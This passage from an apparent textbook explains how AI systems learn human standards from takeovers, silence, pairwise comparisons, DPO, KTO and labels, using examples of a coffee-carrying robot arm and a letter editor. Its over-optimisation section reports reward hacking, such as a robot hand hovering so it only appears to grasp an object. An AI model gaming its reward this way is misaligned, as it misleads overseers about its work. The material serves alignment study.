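Spencer and colleagues assume that a person regards some set of states and actions as good enough. While the robot stays inside the set, the person does nothing, even if they would have acted differently. As soon as it leaves, they take over and bring it back. The learner fits a cost to each state and action, subject to three kinds of constraint:

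- Well before a takeover, the cost is at or below a threshold B.
- Just before a takeover, the cost is above B.
- During a takeover, the person's action costs less than any alternative.

The value of B is arbitrary, and Spencer and colleagues set it to zero. What matters is the boundary where the cost crosses it.

The designer has to define "just before". Suppose the cup is 40, 35, 30, 25, 20 and then 15 centimetres from the laptop at successive steps, and the user grabs the arm at 15. If only the last step counts as bad, the learner places the user's limit between 15 and 20 centimetres, but if the last three count, it places the limit between 25 and 30. A longer window makes sense when people react slowly or when the trouble began some time before they noticed it. In their experiments with a small driving robot, Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps as bad, or about three metres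 of driving.

They compared the method with HG-DAgger, which also lets the person choose when to take over but learns only from what they do while in control. On a sharp right turn with a real car, the method needed 311 steps of expert driving before the car reliably avoided collisions, while HG-DAgger needed only 223. But the HG-DAgger car then weaved along the track, with a jerkiness of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for the other method and 0.0114 for the human driver. It weaved because it had learned mostly from moments when the expert was swerving away from a wall. The other car had also learned what ordinary good driving looked like from the times when the expert didn't intervene.

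Takeovers come closer than the other signals in this section to recovering a limit, and Spencer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an emergency stop alone is enough for a robot to learn to stay within it. But the robot doesn't learn the reason for the limit. The arm may learn to stay 20 centimetres from the laptop without any indication of whether the user is worried about the keyboard, the noise or the papers beside it.

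Their experts were also unusually consistent. In simulation, the expert was a program that intervened at a numerical threshold, and the human driver was told to intervene as consistently as possible. The simulated robot learned slowly under a very strict supervisor, because it never got far enough into trouble to learn from it, and it learned very little from a very lenient one. A user who wants to train his arm quickly therefore has a reason to intervene at some distance other than his real limit.

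People also intervene because of what they expect to happen. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a worktop. A person would probably step in, but would be less likely to if the jar were plastic. In their model, a person who has a particular action in mind takes over with this probability:

P(takeover) = Φ(value of the person's action − value they expect from the robot − effort)

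Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and gives 0.5 at zero. The full model averages this over the actions the person might choose. Applied to the coffee arm, with made-up values:

| Situation | User's action | Expected from the arm | Effort | Probability of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open mug, user beside the arm | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Mug with a lid | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.31 |
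| Open mug, user across the room | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.16 |
| Open mug, user expects the arm to turn in time | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.16 |

In the last two rows, the user will probably do nothing, but he doesn't approve of coffee over his laptop in either. A learner that took inaction as approval would wrongly conclude that he does, whether he did nothing because of his distance or because of his optimism.

MILE trains two networks together, one for the robot's policy and one for what the person thinks the robot will do. The designer sets the effort term by hand, with a different value for each task. This is a weakness for anyone who wants to learn how much loss the person tolerates, because tolerance and effort have the same effect on how often the person intervenes. A user who tolerates a loss of one point and considers getting up a one-point nuisance intervenes exactly as often as a user who tolerates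 no loss and considers getting up a two-point nuisance.

MILE reached 80% success on a real robot arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole, after four rounds of three supervised attempts each. Korkmaz and Bıyık then asked ten people, aged 20 to 28, to supervise the same task and take over whenever they liked. The participants first watched three attempts, so they had some idea of what the arm would do. They intervened around 30–40% of the time, so always predicting "no takeover" would have been right around 60–70% of the time. MILE predicted takeovers better than this baseline and better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds.

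This is reasonable evidence that the model captures something about when people step in. It is stronger than the evidence from the paper's simulations, where the simulated person intervened according to the same formula MILE uses to learn. But predicting a takeover does not show that the learned policy matches the person's standard. The model also uses only the current state, and Korkmaz and Bıyık note that people sometimes wait for a robot to fail in a way they can recover from. A user who waits like this deliberately lets the arm cross his limit.

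Some takeovers have little to do with error. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) observes that people tend to step in when a robot has trouble entering a bottleneck, such as a narrow opening, and hand back control once it is through. The method uses these moments to learn how to get through bottlenecks. That makes sense for this purpose, but a learner trying to infer what the person counts as an error could easily conclude that the robot should stay out of the bottleneck, when it only needed help getting through.

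### When the person says nothing

Most of the time, the person doesn't correct the model, so how silence is interpreted affects more of the data than how corrections are. Spencer and colleagues treat silence as approval. They also cite Loftin and colleagues, whose learner estimates whether a trainer tends more towards praise or criticism and interprets that trainer's silence accordingly.

If a user praises 80% of good moves and scolds 10% of bad ones, he is 4.5 times as likely to stay silent after a bad move as after a good one, so his silence is evidence that the move was bad. If another user never praises the arm but complains about 80% of bad moves, he is five times as likely to stay silent after a good move as after a bad one, so his silence is evidence that the move was good. Many of the people who taught Sophie were probably closer to the first user.

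A draft can also go uncorrected because nobody read it carefully. Suppose 20 drafts in every 100 contain an unsupported claim. The editor reads 70% of the drafts carefully and catches every such claim in those, so she corrects 14 drafts and lets 6 through. Over the following months the model improves until only 5 drafts in 100 contain one. She notices the improvement, begins to trust the model and reads only 20% of the drafts carefully. She now corrects 1 draft in 100 and lets 4 through.

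Her corrections have fallen by a factor of 14, but the errors have fallen only by a factor of 4, so a manager who counts corrections would greatly overestimate the improvement. The effect on training is worse. In the first hundred drafts, she corrected unsupported claims more than twice as often as she passed them. In the later hundred, she passed them four times as often as she corrected them, so a learner that treats every untouched letter as approved would be trained as if she had stopped minding them. Recording which letters she opened would identify some of the ones she didn't check, but people can also open a letter without paying attention to it.

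Correcting a system may change how much people trust it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people three rounds of 30 pictures in which a system had supposedly marked the human faces. The researchers had drawn the marks by hand, with errors in 18 of the 90 pictures. Depending on the group, accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, fell from 90% to 70% or stayed at 80%.

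All the participants said whether the system had got each picture right or wrong. Half of the groups also fixed the mistakes, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from this between rounds. Honeycutt and colleagues expected these participants to trust the system more if it improved and less if it didn't. Instead, the people who fixed mistakes trusted it less than the others did and thought it less accurate, whether or not it had improved. The differences were modest and accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust and 3.5% of the variation in estimated accuracy.

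The proposed explanation is that fixing an error takes more effort than noticing it, so people remember it better. The people who made corrections also had to wait 45 seconds between rounds of simulated learning, which may have lowered their opinion of the system. They could still tell when it was improving, and their ratings of the change didn't differ significantly from those of the people who only judged the pictures.

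If the same thing happens with letters, an editor who makes many corrections may remain suspicious of the model, while one who makes few has less to remind her that it can be wrong. Leaving a letter uncorrected would then be least reliable as a sign of approval when corrections are rare. The experiment didn't test this, because it required everyone to judge every picture, whereas an editor with forty letters left can send them without judging each one.

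## Fine-tuning on comparisons between outputs

When the editor sends a letter unchanged, she may have approved it or never read it. If the system instead shows her two drafts of the same letter and asks which is better, it gets an explicit answer, called a comparative judgement. Training on these judgements usually follows four steps:

1. Take a language model, usually one already fine-tuned on demonstrations, and sample two or more outputs for each prompt.
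2. Ask people which output is better.
3. Fit a reward model, which gives each output a score, to their answers.
4. Adjust the policy so that its outputs score higher, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### From choices to scores

The reward model is often a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, connects these numbers to people's choices. It is noisily rational choice between two options, with β set to 1:

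P(A preferred to B) = exp(score of A) ÷ (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Training minimises a loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the choice the person made:

loss = −log P(the person's actual choice)

Suppose draft A tells the customer that the company will write once the warehouse has confirmed a date, and draft B promises the sofa for 14 March. The reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2, so it predicts that the editor will prefer A with probability 0.73. If she does, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. Training then raises A's score and lowers B's, and the gradient for each score has size 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If each score moved by exactly that much, they would become 1.47 and −0.07, the probability would rise to 0.82 and the loss would fall to 0.19.

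If she prefers B, the loss is 1.31, and training lowers A's score and raises B's with a gradient of magnitude 0.73. This surprising choice therefore has nearly three times the effect of the expected one.

Changing a neural network's scores for these two drafts also changes its scores for similar drafts, so the editor's choice can affect letters she has never seen. Her choice doesn't show whether she objected to the date or to something else in draft B, so which letters it affects depends on what the network treats as similar.

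### The penalty for moving away

The fourth step looks for the policy that maximises

average score − λ × average of log(new probability ÷ starting probability)

Both averages are over outputs from the new policy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The number λ, which most papers write as β, sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

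The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

new probability = starting probability × exp(score ÷ λ) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Zeng and colleagues derived this formula for a person with a default way of choosing. Here, the default is the starting model.

Suppose the starting model writes draft B 90% of the time and draft A the other 10%. With λ = 1 and the original scores, the new policy writes A with probability 0.23. The reward model correctly ranks A higher, but more than three letters out of four are still draft B, which contains the promise of 14 March. With λ = 0.25, the probability of A rises to 0.86. The penalty keeps the new policy close to what the starting model tends to write, whether or not the editor considers it an error.

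### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. They start from the formula for the best policy, take logarithms and rearrange it to give the score:

score = λ × log(new probability ÷ starting probability) + λ × log Z

Calculating Z would require a sum over every possible letter, which is hopeless. But Z is the same for two drafts written for the same prompt, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from the other:

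score of A − score of B = λ × log(new ÷ starting probability of A) − λ × log(new ÷ starting probability of B)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only this difference, so the right-hand side can replace the scores in the loss. The loss then contains only λ and probabilities that the two language models can compute. Minimising it raises the probability of the preferred draft relative to the rejected one, with the largest effect on pairs that the model currently puts in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

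The method doesn't need a separate reward model, reinforcement learning or new outputs sampled during training. It still assumes that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and it has the same penalty built in. It learns only from the pairs it is given, which ideally come from the starting model.

GPT-4 preferred direct preference optimisation's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for summaries from reinforcement learning with a reward model. Human raters comparing the two methods chose direct preference optimisation 58% of the time. The simpler method therefore worked at least as well in this test, but the models had at most 6 billion parameters, and the results don't establish whether the same holds for much larger ones.

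### Why people compare

Comparing two drafts is usually less work than writing a good one. The editor also doesn't have to decide whether a letter deserves a six or a seven, or remember what she gave a six last week. Comparisons can also teach tasks that people can't demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used them to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which anyone could recognise even though nobody could have demonstrated them.

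To teach a robot to do a backflip, a person watched pairs of one- or two-second clips and chose the better one, called a tie or said they couldn't compare them. The system fitted a reward model to these answers while the robot practised to increase its predicted reward, and picked new pairs that several copies of the reward model disagreed on. The backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), writing a reward function by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

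Christiano and colleagues also tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the learner. On eight simulated robotics tasks, the method performed nearly as well with 700 human comparisons per task as ordinary reinforcement learning did with the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, where it learned from 5,500 comparisons per game. In Qbert, it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

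The researchers reported that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also tested both kinds of data in an experiment, where comparisons worked much better for robotics and neither was consistently better for Atari. A program supplied the answers in that experiment, and its scores were perfectly accurate, so the result shows only that comparisons can be easier for a machine to learn from. The researchers based their claim about people on experience.

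Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the full procedure to GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations and then ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because ranking nine outputs gives 36 pairs. They used about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

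The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. Another group of contractors, who had produced no training data, had similar preferences. Reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted the choices of the others 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so there was little room for better predictions.

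The study also measured how often the models broke a rule close to the editor's. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, the trained models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. An editor who rejects every unsupported claim would still reject about a fifth of the trained models' answers. The rate may have stayed this high partly because Ouyang and colleagues asked the contractors to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

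### Comparisons, checks and rubrics in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, Zeng and colleagues still describe training on demonstrations and then on comparisons as the standard process, partly because comparisons are cheaper to collect. Developers now also use verifiable rewards, which come from a program that checks the output, for example by running code against tests or comparing a mathematical answer with the known one. They also use rubric-based grading, in which a language model scores the output against a written list of criteria. Comparisons remain useful for qualities such as tone, which no program can check and few people can define.

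The sources overlap. A language model can use a rubric to choose between two outputs, which produces comparisons without a person. The same algorithms can also use a reward from any source. One of them, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has done well on reasoning tasks, according to Zeng and colleagues. It samples several outputs for a prompt and converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

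As in COACH, a positive advantage makes an output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If four drafts get rubric grades of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 out of 1, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Four much better drafts, graded 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, have the same advantages. The algorithm therefore turns the rubric's absolute grades back into comparisons within the group. If a program gives every draft zero because all four contain an unsupported claim, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

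A check against the order records would match the editor's rule more closely than any number of comparisons would. But someone has to know the rule to write the check, and comparisons are useful because the editor can make them without stating her rule.

### When the score goes up and the letters get worse

A reward model only approximates what people prefer, and the fourth step searches for outputs that it scores highly. Suppose the editor mostly compares ordinary drafts, and the one she prefers usually makes fewer specific claims. A policy trained extensively to maximize the resulting reward model's score might learn to write "Thank you for your message" and nothing else. This letter might score very well because it contains no unsupported claims, but the editor would never send it. She had never compared such a letter with a proper one, so the reward model's training data contained no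 comparison showing that it was worse.

Over-optimisation occurs when raising the reward model's score past some point makes the outputs worse by the person's own judgement. Christiano and colleagues saw it when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it hit the ball back and forth endlessly. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that once feedback stops, the reward model has to estimate the reward in unfamiliar situations and may overestimate it.

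Measuring the effect takes a great many judgements, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. A second reward model learned from its choices, and the researchers then optimised against the second while measuring the first. For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score followed this formula, where d is the square root of the KL divergence:

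gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the size of the learned reward model and how much data it was trained on. The gain rises at first, peaks and then falls. The formula implies that the gain returns to zero when d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes how often GPT-4 prefers the outputs of models trained with such methods.

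More comparisons should allow a policy to move farther before it gets worse. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measures how much they help. A 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the person and labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on these labels. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 answers and had the small model pick the best of N, for many values of N. They then recorded the highest average gain in the large model's score at any N.

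This peak gain rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) only from 2.53 to 3.55. If the curve continued, another improvement of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve in log M fitted about equally well, but growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse in every setting. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

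The proposed explanation is that optimisation resembles picking the best of many random draws. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, the best of n answers is on average about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean for large n. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, which limits how good an answer they can identify. The KL divergence, K, sets a similar limit, so the achievable gain grows roughly as

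√(the smaller of log M and K)

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the limit on K should grow with log M, so each doubling of the data would justify raising it by about 0.7. A tighter limit wastes information in the comparisons, and a looser one risks over-optimisation. The experiments used no human judgements, and they only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy.

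The results are discouraging for anyone who wants a reward model of one editor's judgments. An editor who made fifty comparisons a day would need twelve working days to match the smallest dataset in the experiment and about 24 years to match the largest.

Besides more data and a tighter penalty, the most direct remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes. If the editor sees "Thank you for your message" next to a proper letter, she will choose the letter, and the reward model can learn from that. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, collecting comparisons throughout training avoided the bizarre behaviour that came from collecting them only at the start. Collecting more comparisons does not help when the person is fooled too. For example, OpenAI describes a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to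 grasp the object.

Another remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest. If three models give the empty letter 3, 2.5 and −1, the policy gets −1 and is unlikely to learn to write it. This works when the models' scores differ on unfamiliar outputs, but models trained on the same comparisons may all make the same mistake. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that such ensembles and other pessimistic adjustments reduce over-optimisation, including a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" it.

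Correcting a reward for one known weakness is less promising. For example, PARED's frozen classifier favoured length, and the effect of length can be subtracted from such a reward. The 2024 study found that, for direct preference optimisation and similar methods, correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not fix over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

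### What comparisons can determine

The method recovers the difference in reward between any two outputs for the same prompt if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, the reward model can represent the person's preferences, comparisons are unlimited, and the outputs resemble ones that the person compared. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. A score of 1.2 therefore doesn't show whether the editor would send the letter, and a letter about a sofa that scores 3 isn't necessarily better than a letter about a refund that scores 1. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero, but this was a convention, so zero doesn't mark which answers were good enough.

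The difference between two drafts' scores reflects how consistently the person chooses between them. If the editor prefers one draft 73% of the time, the difference is 1, and if she prefers it 90% of the time, it is 2.2. If she always prefers it, no finite difference fits best, because a larger one always makes her choices more probable. As with demonstrations, an editor who always acts on her preferences gives little evidence of which of two mistakes she considers worse, unless she compares the two directly.

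## Why a ranking does not say which outputs are errors

Suppose the editor compares two drafts of the same letter. Draft A invents a delivery date, and draft B invents a date and a price. She chooses A, although she wouldn't send either. In the training data, her choice looks exactly like a choice between two excellent letters.

More comparisons don't solve this. If we add any constant c to A's score a and B's score b, it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry probability that she chooses A:

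exp(a + c) ÷ (exp(a + c) + exp(b + c)) = exp(a) ÷ (exp(a) + exp(b))

Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 predict that she chooses A 73% of the time, and so do scores of −1.8 and −2.8.

An acceptability threshold is the quality below which a person rejects an output, whatever the alternatives. If the threshold is zero, both drafts are acceptable under the higher pair of scores, and both are errors under the lower pair. Her comparisons fit both pairs equally well.

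The same is true of the robot arm. Its user may prefer a path 15 centimetres from his laptop to one 10 centimetres away, and a path at 40 to one at 35. Even a ranking of every possible path wouldn't show that he would grab the arm on either of the first two paths but neither of the last two. His takeovers give some of that information, because he takes over when a path is no longer good enough.

### Letting the judge reject every option

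Comparisons can locate the threshold if one of the options is to reject everything. Economists call this an outside option. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add it to the usual choice between outputs. Rejecting everything always scores zero, and R is an output's score relative to that:

P(choose an output) = exp(its R) ÷ (1 + sum of exp(R) over all the outputs)

P(reject them all) = 1 ÷ (1 + sum of exp(R) over all the outputs)

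The 1 is the exponential of zero, the score for rejection. Adding a constant to every R would now change the predictions, because that score would stay at zero.

Suppose draft A has an R of −0.5 and draft B has −1.5. The exponentials are 0.61 and 0.22, so the editor chooses A with probability 0.33, B with probability 0.12 and neither with probability 0.55. When she chooses a draft, she chooses A 73% of the time. Ordinary comparisons, which lack the "neither" option, would record only that 73%. With that option, the learner can recover A's score as log(0.33 ÷ 0.55), or about −0.5. The score is negative, so A falls short of her threshold.

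The threshold can vary with the prompt. Rho and Lee expect people to be stricter about a factual question than about a creative one, and the editor may well be stricter about a refund than about a thank-you note. Their method estimates only how far each output is above or below the threshold, not the threshold itself.

The learner also needs to see rejections as often as they really occur. If a designer discards half of the rejections at random, every score rises by log 2, or about 0.69. Draft A then appears to score 0.19 and so appears acceptable.

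For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five annotators to compare each pair of answers. Annotators could choose "Neither response is valid" for pairs so bad that picking a winner was pointless. The researchers left all of these judgements out of the data, which was reasonable for their purpose of training a model to tell better answers from worse ones. But these judgements were probably the most useful ones the annotators gave for learning what they counted as an error.

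The formula also handles near-duplicates badly, a problem that Bobu and colleagues described for robot paths. If the editor sees one draft with an R of −1.5, the formula gives a probability of 0.82 that she rejects it. If she sees five nearly identical copies, the probability that she rejects them all falls to 0.47, although an editor who objects to an invented date would object to it in all five. Rho and Lee consider the approximation tolerable in their setting, but say that similar options would need a better model of the errors in people's choices.

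The method was tested on best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N sampled outputs. Suppose every output for a difficult prompt is bad, but the reward model mistakenly scores one in ten above zero, the threshold for acceptance. The chance of accepting a bad output is 10% with a single sample and 97% with the best of 32 independent samples. In the experiment, false acceptances rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32, even though the average quality of the selected outputs improved.

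Their guardrail raises the required score as the number of samples grows. It samples 16 outputs and accepts the best one if its score is above 0.599. Otherwise it samples 16 more and requires 0.748, and if nothing passes, it can decline to answer. This cut false acceptances from 210 to 63, but raised the number of acceptable outputs rejected from 74 to 548. The same two rounds with a required score of zero produced 225 false acceptances, so the reduction came from requiring higher scores.

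In a small, artificial experiment, a model with 270 million parameters wrote film reviews, and a sentiment classifier stood in for the person, with positive reviews counting as acceptable. The simulated person chose according to the same formula that the learner assumed. Its threshold was the same for every prompt, so the results don't show whether the method can learn thresholds that vary. Rho and Lee didn't compare the method with the obvious alternative, an ordinary reward model with a cut-off based on a few outputs that someone has marked as good or bad.

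A person may reject an output for reasons other than poor quality. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) models a person who accepts or rejects one proposal at a time, and a more distant proposal has to offer a larger gain before the person is likely to accept it. The editor might similarly reject a completely restructured letter because it would take too long to check, even if every claim in it is true.

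### A rule that the score can trade away

A threshold is not much use if the score lets one quality make up for another. Suppose a learner has decided that the editor dislikes both unsupported claims and long letters:

reward = −2 × unsupported claims − 1 × hundreds of words

Her rule counts an unsupported claim as an error however short the letter is. But a 100-word letter with one unsupported claim scores −3, and a 400-word letter with none scores −4, so the learner predicts that she will choose the 100-word letter 73% of the time. No threshold can correct this, because any threshold low enough to accept the 400-word letter also accepts the 100-word one.

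The natural reply is that the learner has the wrong weight. If letters are between 100 and 1,000 words long and unsupported claims have a weight of −10, every letter without an unsupported claim scores −10 or higher and every letter with one scores −11 or lower, so a threshold of −10.5 separates them. A hard constraint that rejects any letter with an unsupported claim works for letters of any length. A neural reward model could also learn the rule, since it doesn't have to score letters by adding up weighted features.

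I think this reply is right, but the learner still has to learn that it needs the larger weight or the constraint. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it infers weights from how consistently a person chooses. Suppose the editor compares a clean letter with one of equal length that contains an unsupported claim, and picks the clean one only 88% of the time because she sometimes reads too fast to notice the claim. The learner infers a weight of −2 for the unsupported claim, which wrongly implies that she would accept one to save a little over 200 words.

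Comparisons in which the clean letter is longer would expose the mistake. The table gives two probabilities that she chooses the clean letter, one if she trades claims against length and one if she follows her rule but misses the claim at a constant rate.

| Extra words in the clean letter | She trades claims against length | She follows a rule but sometimes slips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
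| 200 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 300 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 400 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Ordinary training data may contain few such pairs, because drafts of the same letter tend to have similar lengths. Someone would have to write them deliberately and include letters as long as the longest the system will produce, since a preference that holds for 400 extra words might not hold for 900.

A designer who already knows the rule can build it into the comparisons. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, had four language models answer 100 legal questions from retrieved passages, some of which lacked the necessary evidence. Another model labelled each answer. When the passages contained the evidence, the researchers compared two answers in this order:

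1. Did the model attempt an answer?
2. Did the passages support it?
3. Was it correct?
4. Was it complete?

The first question on which two answers differed decided the comparison, so completeness could never make up for a lack of support. When the evidence was missing, only the first question counted, and declining to answer ranked above answering.

This gave 3,600 comparisons, but Franzone and colleagues kept only 1,220 after discarding the ties. When the evidence was missing, two invented answers tied, and so did two proper refusals. The labels had shown which of these answers were errors, but the pairs did not. Franzone and colleagues also found that differences in length between the answers biased the data, and that balancing the lengths considerably improved the reward models' judgements of legal answers.

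### When the judge cannot decide

People may also be unable to say which of two outputs is better. Flanigan and Si (2026) argue in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that a person often has several priorities that can conflict, and that a forced choice hides this. Their model adds up the evidence for each option separately. It treats the person as indifferent if there is little evidence for either option, and as conflicted if there is a lot for both, in nearly equal amounts.

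Suppose the editor must choose between a warm letter and a clearer one, and then between two ways of signing off. In the table, a total below 0.25 means indifference. Above that, a difference of less than a quarter of the total means conflict.

| Choice | For the first option | For the second | Difference | Total | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm letter or clear letter | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.95 | Conflict |
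| "Kind regards" or "Best wishes" | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Indifference |

The Bradley–Terry model makes the same prediction in both cases because the difference is 0.05 in each. But the editor might want to choose between the two letters herself, while she would happily leave the sign-off to the system. Neither preference implies that she would reject both options, since both letters may be good enough to send. So an interface that offers only "neither is acceptable" gives her no way to say that she can't choose.

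Flanigan and Si looked for signs of indecision in interviews from an earlier study, in which 20 people talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed at least one sign, and eight showed signs in at least two choices. One person said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common when people think aloud, so the count probably overstates how often they were undecided. Choosing between letters is also usually much easier than choosing between patients.

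Flanigan and Si simulated an undecided person who, when forced to choose, flipped a coin, followed their most important priority or picked the option most like themselves. The learner assumed ordinary noisy choice, and its estimates of the person's priorities were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Its decisions were still good on average, losing only 0.5% to 2.6% of the typical gap between the best and worst options, but in the worst case they lost 17% to 39% of the largest gap. The worst case matters more to an editor who wants to stop every bad letter than to someone who wants good letters on average.

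Letting the simulated person report indecision made the estimates of their priorities much more accurate. In one setting, the error after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2. It was 0.34 when the learner discarded undecided answers, and 0.16 when it forced choices from a person who always behaved exactly as it assumed. An undecided answer is informative because it shows that the priorities nearly balance or hardly matter. Asking the person to distinguish conflict from indifference barely improved the estimates.

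Wang and colleagues did not offer a tie because they wanted annotators to look closely at small differences instead of avoiding a choice. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might report indecision to avoid the effort of choosing, which their simulated people never did. Their learner also selected which questions to ask, so the benefit of allowing indecision may be smaller when the questions are random. Offering the option to only half of a group of real annotators would help settle how much this matters.

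Comparisons between two drafts of one letter can't reveal some standards. Suppose the editor wants customers with the same complaint to get the same compensation. She doesn't mind whether it is £20 or £50, so she has no preference between two drafts that differ only in the amount. An error occurs only when one customer gets £20 and another with the same complaint gets £50. Flanigan and Si prove that, for extreme cases of such standards, no number of comparisons of this kind can reveal how much weight a person gives them.

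Even the rule against unsupported claims has two versions. The editor may want as many letters as possible to be free of such claims, or she may consider the whole system a failure if it lets a single unsupported claim through. Flanigan and Si point out that a person may not know which version of a priority they hold.

### Labels and ratings

A simpler way to find the threshold is to show the editor one draft and ask whether it is acceptable. This is the reject-all formula with a single output, so her answers determine the zero point without any comparison.

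*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to fine-tune a language model on such labels. For each output, the method calculates the model's movement, log(new probability ÷ starting probability), which direct preference optimisation also uses.

*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the value that training tries to increase as follows:

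value of a good output = good weight × σ(β × (movement − z₀))

value of a bad output = bad weight × σ(β × (z₀ − movement))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how quickly the value levels off. When β is 1 and z₀ is 0, training that halves the probability of a letter the editor marked as bad raises σ from 0.5 to 0.67. The method is named after Kahneman and Tversky, whose experiments suggested that people typically feel losses about 2.25 times as strongly as equal gains. A designer can similarly use the two weights to make bad outputs count more, but the weights don't show which errors the editor considers more serious.

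The reference point z₀ isn't her threshold either, because Ethayarajh and colleagues define it as the model's average movement over its own outputs, which depends on how far training has gone. The labels contain information about her threshold, but the method uses them to change the model. Training a classifier on the same labels would be a better way to estimate the threshold itself.

Ethayarajh and colleagues report that their method matched or outperformed direct preference optimisation on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. For many of the tests, they split comparisons into separate labels, marking the preferred output "good" and the other "bad". If the editor had preferred draft A to draft B, A would have been labelled good despite its invented date. They also report that the method's success doesn't depend on labels made this way, and that it worked with up to 90% fewer good examples,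 which would suit an editor who mostly marks mistakes. But these results concern the quality of the trained model's outputs, and don't show that the model learned which outputs people count as errors.

Ratings contain more detail than good-or-bad labels. In the study by Wang and colleagues, annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5 before comparing answers. Differences in the helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the comparisons. But in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the annotators still consistently preferred one answer, so the comparisons contained information that the ratings did not.

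Reward models trained on helpfulness ratings and on comparisons performed about equally well on RewardBench, a standard test. A model trained on ratings scored 93.0, and the best model trained only on comparisons scored 92.7. Training the ratings model further on comparisons raised its score to 93.7. However, RewardBench tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers, so these scores don't show whether ratings identify errors better than comparisons do.

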